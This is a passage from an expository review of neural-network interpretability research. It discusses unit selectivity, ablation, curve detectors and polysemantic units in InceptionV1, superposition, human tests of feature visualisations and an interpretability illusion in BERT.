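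This makes Freiesleben's inference about the 37 airplane units doubtful. He inferred that removing the whole group would do little harm because removing any single unit did little, but in VGG-16 a group of 20 units accounted for nearly all of the network's ability to recognise a category. This doesn't fully answer his challenge, because those 20 units were all important to the same scene but most of them may detect different things. No one in these studies removed every unit for one object and then tested whether the network could still recognise that object. A scene classifier has no output for *snow*, so the evidence that a unit plays the role of *snow* has to come from which scenes the network recognises less accurately without it. For a bed unit, one would expect those scenes to be hostels and bedrooms. Not every unit specialises in this way. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*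 (2019) found some units that mattered to most categories, some that mattered to a few, and some that mattered to none.

A network that generates images permits a more direct test, because the object appears in the output. Bau and colleagues also studied generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images resembling a training set and need no labels. In one that generated churches, switching off 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree area. The other objects stayed, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors only in plausible places, such as where a window had been, and not in the sky.

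Of the experiments on image networks here, the tree experiment comes closest to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions, and he considers generative networks more promising than classifiers. But it does not show that one unit corresponds to one concept. It took 20 units to remove about half of the trees, and a network that generates kitchens sometimes drew windows when its best-known window unit was inactive.

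### Why measures of selectivity disagree

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with an index that compares two averages:

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) ÷ (μ_A + μ_other)

Here μ_A is the unit's mean activation for pictures in category A, and μ_other is its mean activation for all other pictures. The index is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if the unit responds to nothing outside A. Because the index uses only averages, a unit can score close to 1 while responding to few of the pictures in A. For example, if a unit has an activation of 10 for one in ten butterfly pictures and one in a thousand other pictures, and 0 for the rest, its means are 1 and 0.01. Its index is then 0.98, even though it does not respond to 90% of the butterfly pictures.

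Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on about 5,200 units in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One unit could pass for a detector of Monarch butterflies or for a very poor one, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Result for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 most activating pictures that show Monarchs | 98% |
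| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarch pictures that are among those 60 | 5% |
| Share of Monarchs above the best threshold, minus the share of other pictures above it | 0.82 |
| Share of pictures above that threshold that are not Monarchs | over 99% |

The last two results can both be true because Monarchs are rare, appearing in only 1,241 of the roughly 720,000 pictures. A unit that wrongly accepts a tenth of the other pictures produces about 72,000 false alarms, far more than the 1,241 correct detections it would make if it recognized every Monarch.

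Gale and colleagues conclude that none of the units they examined, including the butterfly unit, deserves to be called an object detector. Yet the difference of 0.82 between the two shares corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent. The butterfly unit is better than unit 150, the aeroplane detector of Bau and colleagues, by the measure they applied to it. The two groups agree more about how units behave than about what to call them, and Gale and colleagues accept that the choice is partly terminological. They suggest that a reasonable detector should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms.

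The butterfly unit had an activation of zero for 72 of the Monarch pictures, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that one unit holds the concept. Gale and colleagues used only pictures that the network classified correctly, so the network recognised those 72 butterflies without any signal from this unit. Other units must have carried the information.

Bowers and colleagues found perfectly selective units, which responded to only one letter or word, in small networks built to model short-term memory. These units appeared when a network had to hold several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. This may be because patterns spread over many units become ambiguous when several patterns are active together, so a separate unit for each item helps a network hold several items at once. An image classifier processes one picture at a time, so it doesn't need separate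 units for this purpose. The idea would fit with the discovery of concept cells in a part of the brain that people need for memory, but Gale and colleagues caution that the memory networks were far smaller than AlexNet, and size might explain the difference.

### Selectivity without benefit or training

Training experiments suggest that networks do not need selective units to perform well. Freiesleben describes work in which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training objective that could encourage or discourage selectivity for categories. Discouraging selectivity did not necessarily reduce accuracy and could even improve it, while encouraging it made performance worse. Zhou and colleagues saw a related effect when they switched off a random half of the units in one layer during each step of training. The trained network had far fewer interpretable units in that layer, and losing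 any one of them did much less harm to any category, but overall accuracy was only 2 per cent lower.

So a network can recognise scenes about as well when its knowledge is spread across many units as when much of it is concentrated in a few. Ordinary networks still rely on their selective units, as the ablations show. The selectivity index is also not quite the right measure, because it concerns the categories that the network has to name. A unit that fires for snow in ski resorts, on mountains and on glaciers would have a low score for each of them. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that the units that best matched a concept were those that mattered to many scene categories. Training against selectivity for categories might not affect such units.

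Baek and colleagues (2021) reported face-selective units in networks whose weights were still random, so those units cannot be evidence of learning. A large untrained network computes thousands of random combinations of its input, and some of them may respond more strongly to the typical layout of a face. A researcher who finds a face unit in a trained network therefore needs to show that it is more selective for faces than the most selective unit in an untrained copy.

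Le and colleagues had compared a network before and after training in 2011. Before training, its best unit scored 67.0 per cent on faces, barely above the 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". After training, the best unit scored 81.7 per cent. For cats, the untrained network reached 66.0 per cent and the trained one about 75 per cent. In that network, training produced most of the ability to detect faces and cats. This does not conflict with Baek's result, because a unit can respond more to faces on average and still be almost useless for detecting them.

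### Testing for concepts across a whole layer

Most of these experiments used networks that are now more than a decade old. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) present the search for meaning in single neurons as an early line of work. They also warn that researchers can't assume a network divides up the world in the way they chose to test.

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick looked at the combined output of all the units in a layer. The title refers to unit tests in software engineering, which are small checks that a program meets its specification. Their specification came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts apply to things in the world, combine to form larger concepts, and cause behaviour. They tested five image networks, including two from CLIP, on drawings that combined one of three layouts,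 one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. Each of the 18 combinations had an invented name, such as "dax" for a horizontal arrangement of smooth ovals.

Three of the tests went fairly well:

- Grounding: a change to the relevant feature of a drawing should change the name that the network gives it. The networks were right about 98 per cent of the time. When almost every training example of a name had the same colour, the pretrained networks fell to about 75 per cent on drawings that broke the pattern, still far above the 5.6 per cent expected from guessing.
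- Reuse: *vertical* should look the same inside the network whether the shapes are ovals or rectangles. Simple classifiers that had learned to read the layout from one set of combinations also worked on others, with about 75 per cent accuracy in the harder version of the test.
- Modularity: deleting *vertical* from the network's activations should leave *oval* intact. It mostly did, though not always when the researchers had few combinations to learn from.

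All five networks failed the fourth test, a test of causality. The researchers deleted the information about layout from the activations and asked for the name again. If the networks had used that information to choose the name, their answers should have become random with respect to layout, but they remained far better than random. The networks' output contained a usable representation of *vertical*, but the step that chose the name seemed to use other information.

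Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The network may represent *dax* as a whole alongside its parts, and use the whole to produce the name. Or the deletion may have failed, because they removed only the single direction that best separated one layout from another, and the same information could have remained in other directions. Deleting more directions did not show which explanation was right, because the networks then got worse at everything, including the properties that the researchers had meant to preserve. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the networks lack concepts in Fodor's sense. It is better evidence against the common assumption that a network uses any concept that can be read from its activations.

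## The curve detectors and the cat-and-car unit of InceptionV1

Lovering and Pavlick could read a concept from a whole layer, but this did not show that the network used it. A slower approach is to trace the connections into and out of a few units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Zoom In* (2020) for InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They described units that seem to detect only curves, which supports the claim that single units can represent human concepts. They also described a unit that fires for both cats and cars, which counts against that claim.

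### Seven arguments about curves

An early layer, 3b, has ten units that fire for curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study them in *Curve Detectors* because most researchers already accept that networks contain edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and 3b is close enough to the input that a person can trace every connection back to the pixels.

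The first of seven arguments for calling these units curve detectors is feature visualisation. A picture optimised to make one of the units fire always comes out as a curve. Everything in an optimised picture is there because it raised the activation, whereas a curve in a photograph might only accompany whatever excites the unit. Sets of pictures optimised with a penalty for resembling each other also showed only curves, so the units are unlikely to have a second trigger of similar strength. They could have a weaker one, since the method shows only what activates a unit most strongly. Other researchers have also questioned how far to trust such pictures at all.

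Dataset examples cover the rest of the activation range. For one unit, 3b:379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing their activations. Clear curves in the right orientation activated the unit most, flattened or tilted curves activated it less, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited it most. The optimised pictures are therefore unlikely to be oddities unrelated to how the unit usually behaves.

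Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to 3b:379 by multiplying that unit's activation by its weight. They then used feature visualisation to draw the contributions, and the drawings showed curves.

Across the dataset, 3b:379 fires in about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most curves appear to activate it little or not at all. When the team weighted each activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors, because their drawings revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but the layer below consists partly of detectors for lines and simpler curves, so a drawing of its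 contributions would tend to look curved anyway. Gale and colleagues wanted a detector to have more hits than misses, and 3b:379 might well fail that test.

Artificial stimuli test whether the unit responds to curves themselves or to something else that curves in photographs share, such as the shading of round objects. Bare computer-drawn curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. The team also drew angles, to see whether any shape pointing the right way would activate the unit. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew steadily as the team rounded off the corner. However, changes in a curve that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the unit's response to curves is much more brittle than human perception of them.

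When the photographs are rotated, one unit gradually stops firing as the unit for the next orientation starts. This is evidence against the ten units detecting ten different curved things, such as arches and bowls. The set leaves two large gaps in the range of orientations, which units responding to two orientations help to fill.

The other three arguments come from the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights links each simpler curve detector in the layer below to a full one in 3b. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the full detector adds up short pieces of curve in the right places. Pieces with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Another kind of stimulus that strongly activated the detector would need strong weights of its own, and the researchers saw no sign of any. They found many small weights whose role they don't understand, and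 they concede that some rare stimulus other than a curve might make the units fire.

The outgoing weights of the curve detectors suggest that the network uses them. They connect to units in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, where a signal about curves would be useful. This is stronger evidence than we have for most famous units, but measuring how much the final classification depends on the signal requires ablation.

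Even a convincing explanation of the weights could have been made up to fit them. To test their explanation in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set every weight by hand according to the algorithm they believed they had found. They report that the handmade units approximate the trained ones on artificial curves over a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves, but a comparison on artificial curves can't show that the trained units do nothing else.

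This evidence shows that a unit can track something a person can describe, but not that it tracks a concept people already had. The same layers contain "high-low frequency detectors", which fire where fine detail meets a smooth area, such as the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues say the same seven arguments work for these units, but they had not expected to find such units and were confused by them at first. Labels can also be a matter of judgement. Unit 4a:406, one layer after the curve detectors, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with odd secondary responses, until photographs showed that it fired for the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

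### How the network builds a car and a dog's head

In later layers, units combine parts. A car unit in layer 4c fires when window detectors are active in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheel detectors are active in the lower part, so it should respond less to the same parts upside down. Because the unit depends on how the parts are arranged, it is evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that image networks recognise little more than texture. Its weights also link *car* to *wheel* and *window*. Räz counts such links as part of a concept's meaning, though these cover only what a car looks like.

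The dog-head circuit shows how a unit can respond to different views of one thing, which is a small part of what makes concept cells impressive. ImageNet includes about a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many units for dogs. Over three layers, one set of units detects heads facing left, a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units take input from both sets and fire whichever way the head faces. Position matters throughout the circuit, so units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. The final units take input about left-facing and right-facing heads from regions that extend in opposite directions, so that the snouts line up.

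Olah and colleagues were surprised that training didn't produce a cruder unit, one that fires for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They acknowledge that parts of heads also reach the final units by more direct routes. When they wrote, they had yet to test their account by editing the weights.

### What unit 4e:55 responds to

The unit that fires for cats and cars is number 55 in layer 4e. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had described it three years earlier, using the same penalty for resemblance that later produced nothing but curves for the curve detectors. The method optimises several pictures at once. For each picture, the program makes a table G that records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer fires in the same places:

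Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) × aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

It then looks for pictures that activate the unit strongly but whose tables differ as much as possible, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

If a unit responds to one thing, the method should produce variations on that thing. For one unit in a later layer, it produced several kinds of ball. The method can also correct a hasty label. A unit in layer 4a looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, but some of its varied pictures had no eyes and all had fur, and its dataset examples included a spoon with a fur-like texture. For unit 4e:55, the method produced cats, foxes and cars.

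Olah and colleagues deny that the unit detects a shape shared by faces and cars, although the front of a car, with two headlights above a grille, looks a little like a face. They point out that the optimised pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. The legs are the strongest evidence for their view, since they look like neither a face nor a car.

The argument is good but not conclusive. The penalty forces the pictures to differ and sometimes adds irrelevant details, such as stray eyes. The argument also depends on a person's judgment that whiskers and car fronts have nothing in common, and networks use some patterns that people don't notice. The method that settled the question about clocks would be a better test. It would show whether cats and cars excite 4e:55 through different units in the layer below, which would mean it has two triggers, or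 through the same units, which would mean the two share a feature.

Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. This label depends on people's judgment of what is related. The dog-head units respond to both left-facing and right-facing dogs, but people don't call them polysemantic because they already group both under one concept.

Polysemantic units make the weights hard to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections.

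### Superposition: three features in two units

InceptionV1's handling of cars suggests why mixed units exist. Layer 4c has a unit that responds to cars, but the next layer has no equivalent. Instead, *car* is spread over several units that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs in layer 4c, so an inability to do so can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves units. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

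A small example shows how. Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and must store three features, *cat*, *car* and *tree*. Each feature, when present, adds a fixed pair of numbers to the two activations, which can be negative in this simplified network:

| Feature present | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Tree | −1 | 0 |

On a graph, the pairs are three arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others. Unit A's activation rises equally for cats and cars, so anyone who studied it alone would see a unit that responds to both, like 4e:55.

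The next layer detects a cat by multiplying the two activations by the cat's pair of numbers and adding the results. For a picture of a cat, that gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The car's numbers give 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, or about −0.5, and the tree's numbers also give about −0.5. These two negative values are interference, a false signal that arises because three arrows can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. A function that turns negative totals into zero removes the interference, so the next layer receives 1, 0 and 0.

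The readings become inaccurate when features appear together. If a picture contains a cat and a car, the activations are 1 and 0, and the readings are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and 0 for tree. The network detects the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that no later calculation could distinguish this picture from an empty one.

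Packing therefore reduces error when features are rare. Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which two features share one unit, one as a positive activation and the other as a negative one. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the unit is wrong only when both are present, and the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, packing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

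Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces such arrangements by itself. They gave small networks two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit, but they say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

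### Does packing save the human concepts?

Someone who believes that networks learn human concepts can answer the objection from 4e:55 by claiming that InceptionV1 has *cat* and *car* as separate concepts and packs them into shared units. A more cautious answer is only that a single unit is the wrong place to look for a concept.

The cautious answer doesn't depend on superposition. The rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet would turn clean units into mixed ones without losing any information, even in a layer with enough units to give every feature its own. This answer drops the claim that single units hold concepts but keeps the claim that the network has them. It also makes supporting evidence easier to find. A layer contains infinitely many weighted mixtures of units, and Shi and colleagues note that simple classifiers can read a wide range of properties even from untrained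 networks. Finding a mixture that tracks cats is therefore weak evidence unless the network uses that mixture. Single units are still not arbitrary places to look, since the rotation removed most of AlexNet's matches with human concepts.

The packing answer is hard to refute because a defender can describe any unit as a sum of features and add another feature whenever a new trigger turns up. The defender needs an independent definition of a feature to rule anything out. Elhage and colleagues considered three. If a feature is any function of the input, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If it is a property that people can understand, we assume what is in dispute. They leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, but they admit that this is slightly circular. If a bigger network still mixed cats with cars,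 a defender could say that it wasn't big enough. McDougall's "valley of confused abstractions" has the same flaw.

Mixed units may also have causes other than lack of space. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) allows that superposition may explain only some of them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with room for every feature, where mixed units still formed because the random starting weights happened to push several features towards the same unit. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

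Still, the packing explanation can be tested. Features that share a unit should appear in the same photographs less often than features that don't, so finding them together just as often would count against it. A version of InceptionV1 with many more units in layer 4e should also separate cats from cars. If it still mixed them despite having spare units, a shortage of units couldn't be the reason.

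The most direct test would be to estimate a direction for *cat* and another for *car* in that layer, delete one, and see what the network can no longer recognise. Deleting one direction should also weaken recognition of the other object somewhat, as in the example above, where deleting the cat direction lowers the reading for a lone car from 1 to 0.75. But if deleting either direction always left the network unable to recognise both cats and cars, that would be evidence that the network treats them as one thing. The packing answer would then be wrong, and so would the claim that the network has both human concepts.

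Passing these tests would show that the network packs features together, but not that those features match human concepts. Some might be like the high-low frequency detectors, or stranger. Researchers can look for the features without deciding beforehand what they should be by using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to InceptionV1's early layers and found that at least some units that people had been unable to interpret contribute to features they can interpret. This is encouraging for the packing answer, but it may not extend from the curves and edges detected in early layers to the cats and cars that 4e:55 responds to.

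## Tests of whether visualisations and top-activating images can be trusted

The claim that unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars rests largely on people's interpretations of computer-generated pictures. Since 2020, researchers have tested this method directly, usually by showing people a unit's pictures and asking them to predict how the unit will respond.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

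Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activated it. They also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The reference images were feature visualisations in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

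The ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with visualisations and 92 per cent with photographs. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance. The visualisations were therefore informative, but less so than the photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with scores of 72 per cent for visualisations and 91 per cent for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating picture, as in many publications, they scored about 65 per cent with visualisations and 73 per cent with photographs.

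Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored only slightly higher on units that Olah and his co-authors had singled out in 2017 than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. This gives little support to critics' suspicion that published visualisations showed unusually clear units.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the participants were also tested on photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. That seems right if the goal is to learn what a network does with ordinary pictures.

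But even 92 per cent is weak evidence that units represent human concepts, because participants could pick the right photograph by matching stripes or a shade of green in the references. The researchers found that pictures for the easy units tended to show clear objects or parts of objects, while some of the hard units matched no human concept. They were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

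### Do visualisations separate causes from coincidences?

Supporters of feature visualisation had claimed that, unlike a photograph, it isolates the cause of a unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that someone who knew this cause could predict how hiding part of a photograph would affect the activation.

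The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of it. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who had learned that the unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

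Participants were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images and 67 per cent of the time with visualisations. Those who saw photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and visualisations scored between 66 and 67 per cent. Simple rules that ignored the unit did nearly as well. For example, always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers also took the test and beat the other participants by only one to six points, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

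The task was hard for reasons unrelated to the visualisations. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, and in some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally. People did better when the difference in activation was larger. These problems may have hidden a small benefit from the visualisations, but they affected every kind of reference image, and the claim was that visualisations have an advantage over photographs.

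Newer visualisation methods may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same occlusion task with 174 participants and several visualisation methods, including a newer one called MACO. The method did affect how often people chose correctly. However, the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a category that people had named in advance, so the result may not carry over to units in middle layers.

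*VITAL* (2025) presents a later method and compares it with MACO. Its 58 participants rated how well each visualisation fitted a word or a set of strongly activating photographs, and described some visualisations in their own words. By these measures, VITAL's visualisations were easier to understand. But a visualisation can look like the photographs that most strongly activate a unit without helping people predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph, so these ratings don't resolve the doubt that the occlusion task raised.

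### Larger networks are no easier to read

If networks form more human-like concepts as they improve, we might expect their units to become easier to interpret. McDougall's "valley of confused abstractions" and the superposition hypothesis both give reasons to expect this.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the idea on nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Two were CLIP models, trained on 400 million pictures rather than ImageNet's one million. More than 1,900 people did the two-photograph task for 767 randomly chosen units, with about 30 people per unit.

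With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were also no easier to interpret. With visualisations as references, scores tended to fall as the networks became more accurate.

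This counts against the hope that single units will come to match human concepts as networks grow. It is weaker evidence on whether the networks have the concepts, because a larger network might hold them in combinations of units, which this test did not examine. Both CLIP models were an exception, with units in later layers clearly easier to interpret than units in earlier ones. The same designs trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large collections may make late layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

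### Do visualisations take the same route through the network?

The human studies show that visualisations help less than photographs, but not why. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for the reason inside the network. If a visualisation of a *cat* unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units across the layers as a photograph of a cat.

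They used an ordinary, unaltered InceptionV1 and units in its last layer, where each unit's category is known. They picked ten categories at random and made ten visualisations for each. Then they ran the visualisations and photographs through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. To compare two pictures, they ranked all the activations in a layer for each picture and calculated how well the rankings agreed, a measure known as Spearman's correlation. Finally they put the results on a scale:

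similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) ÷ (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its category, r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same category, and r_diff is the average correlation between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means a cat visualisation resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than a pizza photograph does.

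The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The low scores therefore extended into middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had found detectors for parts of objects. Low scores in only the earliest layers would have been harmless, since a visualisation can have odd colours or textures and still show a cat. The visualisations seem to activate the *cat* unit through different intermediate processing than photographs of cats do.

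Unfamiliar content alone can't explain why visualisations fail the test. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar thing produced more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of the same category. Visualisations may be much stranger than anything in NINCO, though, so their strangeness could still explain the failure.

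Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is good for the units they tested, but it's less clear how far the conclusion extends, because they tested ten categories in the last layer of one network, and most of the famous visualisations show units in earlier layers. The signal for a curve detector in layer 3b, for example, passes through only a few layers, so it has less room to take an unusual route.

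Passing the test would not make a visualisation trustworthy either. If every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, the visualisation of a unit that responds only to grass could be a realistic cow in a meadow. It would pass the test but mislead anyone who concluded that the unit detects cows.

### What the extremes of a function can reveal

Better visualisations might pass the test, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well a perfect visualisation would let someone predict a unit's activation for a new picture. They treated the unit as a function f that turns a picture x into an activation f(x). A perfect visualisation would include the pictures with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with the values of those activations, f_max and f_min.

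Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max limits the error to half the range. Their theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error.

The reason is that two units can share the same highest and lowest pictures, with activations of 1 and 0, while a third picture's activation is close to 1 in one unit and close to 0 in the other. Both units have the same visualisation, so any rule that predicts activations from it must make the same prediction, p, for both. The two errors are about 1 − p and p, which add up to 1, so at least one of them is about a half or more. For the same reason, nobody could be certain from the visualisation even whether the third picture's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

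Knowing more about the function helps little. The result still holds if the function consists of flat pieces joined together, or if it only ever rises as its inputs rise. Visualisation is fully reliable for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input, but a picture has many thousands of inputs. If we know a sufficiently low limit on how steeply the activation can change, we can at least tell whether a new picture's activation is nearer the top or bottom of the range.

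The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't conflict with the 82 per cent that Borowski's participants scored, since people may guess well about the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case result and leave open how often such misleading units occur, but they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The same argument applies to a unit's top photographs, because knowing a few of a function's highest values doesn't determine the rest. The theorem is therefore less evidence of a weakness specific to visualisation than a reason to measure a unit's responses across their whole range.

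The researchers did find what they call preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the direction of greatest increase in activation turned as the program optimised the images. Units whose paths began straighter tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turn and people's scores. A measure of how straight the whole path was showed no such relation.

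Someone who controls a network can also deliberately make its visualisations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples.

### Why the strongest images mislead

Dataset examples avoid one of these problems because they are natural images, which the network processes as it does any others. But they still include only those that activate the unit most strongly.

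In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much the use of extreme photographs matters. They repeated the two-photograph task for two networks, keeping the same reference images but asking people to judge less extreme photographs. At the first step down, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about one picture in a hundred activated the unit more. In a collection the size of ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million pictures, that is about 12,800 pictures. People's scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with visualisations. Scores dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

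This comparison would be unfair if a unit responded to different things at high and low activations. The researchers looked for a separate peak of very high activations and found only a smooth decline. That makes two distinct kinds of behaviour less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a unit could fire for cats and for cars at overlapping strengths and still show a smooth curve.

Every unit also has nine top-ranked images, even if it has no clear preference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that some of a unit's highest-ranked images activate it only weakly relative to its median, which suggests that the unit has no clear preference. Its method excludes such images before the unit is described. Changing the cut-off had little effect on the quality of the descriptions, so this may be a minor problem for most units in the network tested.

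A more serious problem is how researchers check their labels. They often show people a unit's top images with a description and ask whether the two match. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises this method because it ignores weaker activations and doesn't test whether other images that fit the description also activate the unit. For example, the top images for Gale's butterfly unit matched its description, but other images that fit the description did not reliably activate it. *Beyond Top Activations* proposes calculating the correlation, across all inputs, between how well the description fits and how strongly the unit activates. Goh and colleagues addressed the problem in CLIP by sampling images from a unit's whole range of activations.

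*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) drops the assumption that a unit has one label. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations for each concept, then assigns the concept a range around that mean. A moderate activation might then indicate one concept and a high activation another. If a unit works this way, its top-activating images accurately reflect one range but give no information about the others.

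### One unit, three meanings

The choice of dataset can mislead as badly as the choice of top images. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, while looking for meaningful units in BERT, a Google language model. They ran sentences from a question-and-answer website through the model, and the ones that most activated unit 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. The unit therefore appeared to detect song titles, or perhaps questions of that form.

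They then tried the same unit with sentences from Wikipedia. The sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Any one of these sets would have supported a confident label, but the labels have nothing obvious in common.

To find out whether unit 221 was unusual, the team chose other units at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most in a given dataset. They did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of units, and added sets of ten random sentences for comparison. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random:

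| Source of the ten sentences | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them, but they changed with the dataset. Across the four datasets, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random mixtures of units also looked as meaningful as individual units.

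Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets differ so much that a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's activations which dataset it came from, so the top sentences from each lie in separate regions of BERT's activation space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together within a region. The neighbours of the top-ranked sentence therefore also rank high and share its subject, so even an arbitrary direction seems to have a theme. Third, the people who judged the sentences contributed to the illusion. One found patterns in only 56 per cent of cases, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per case.

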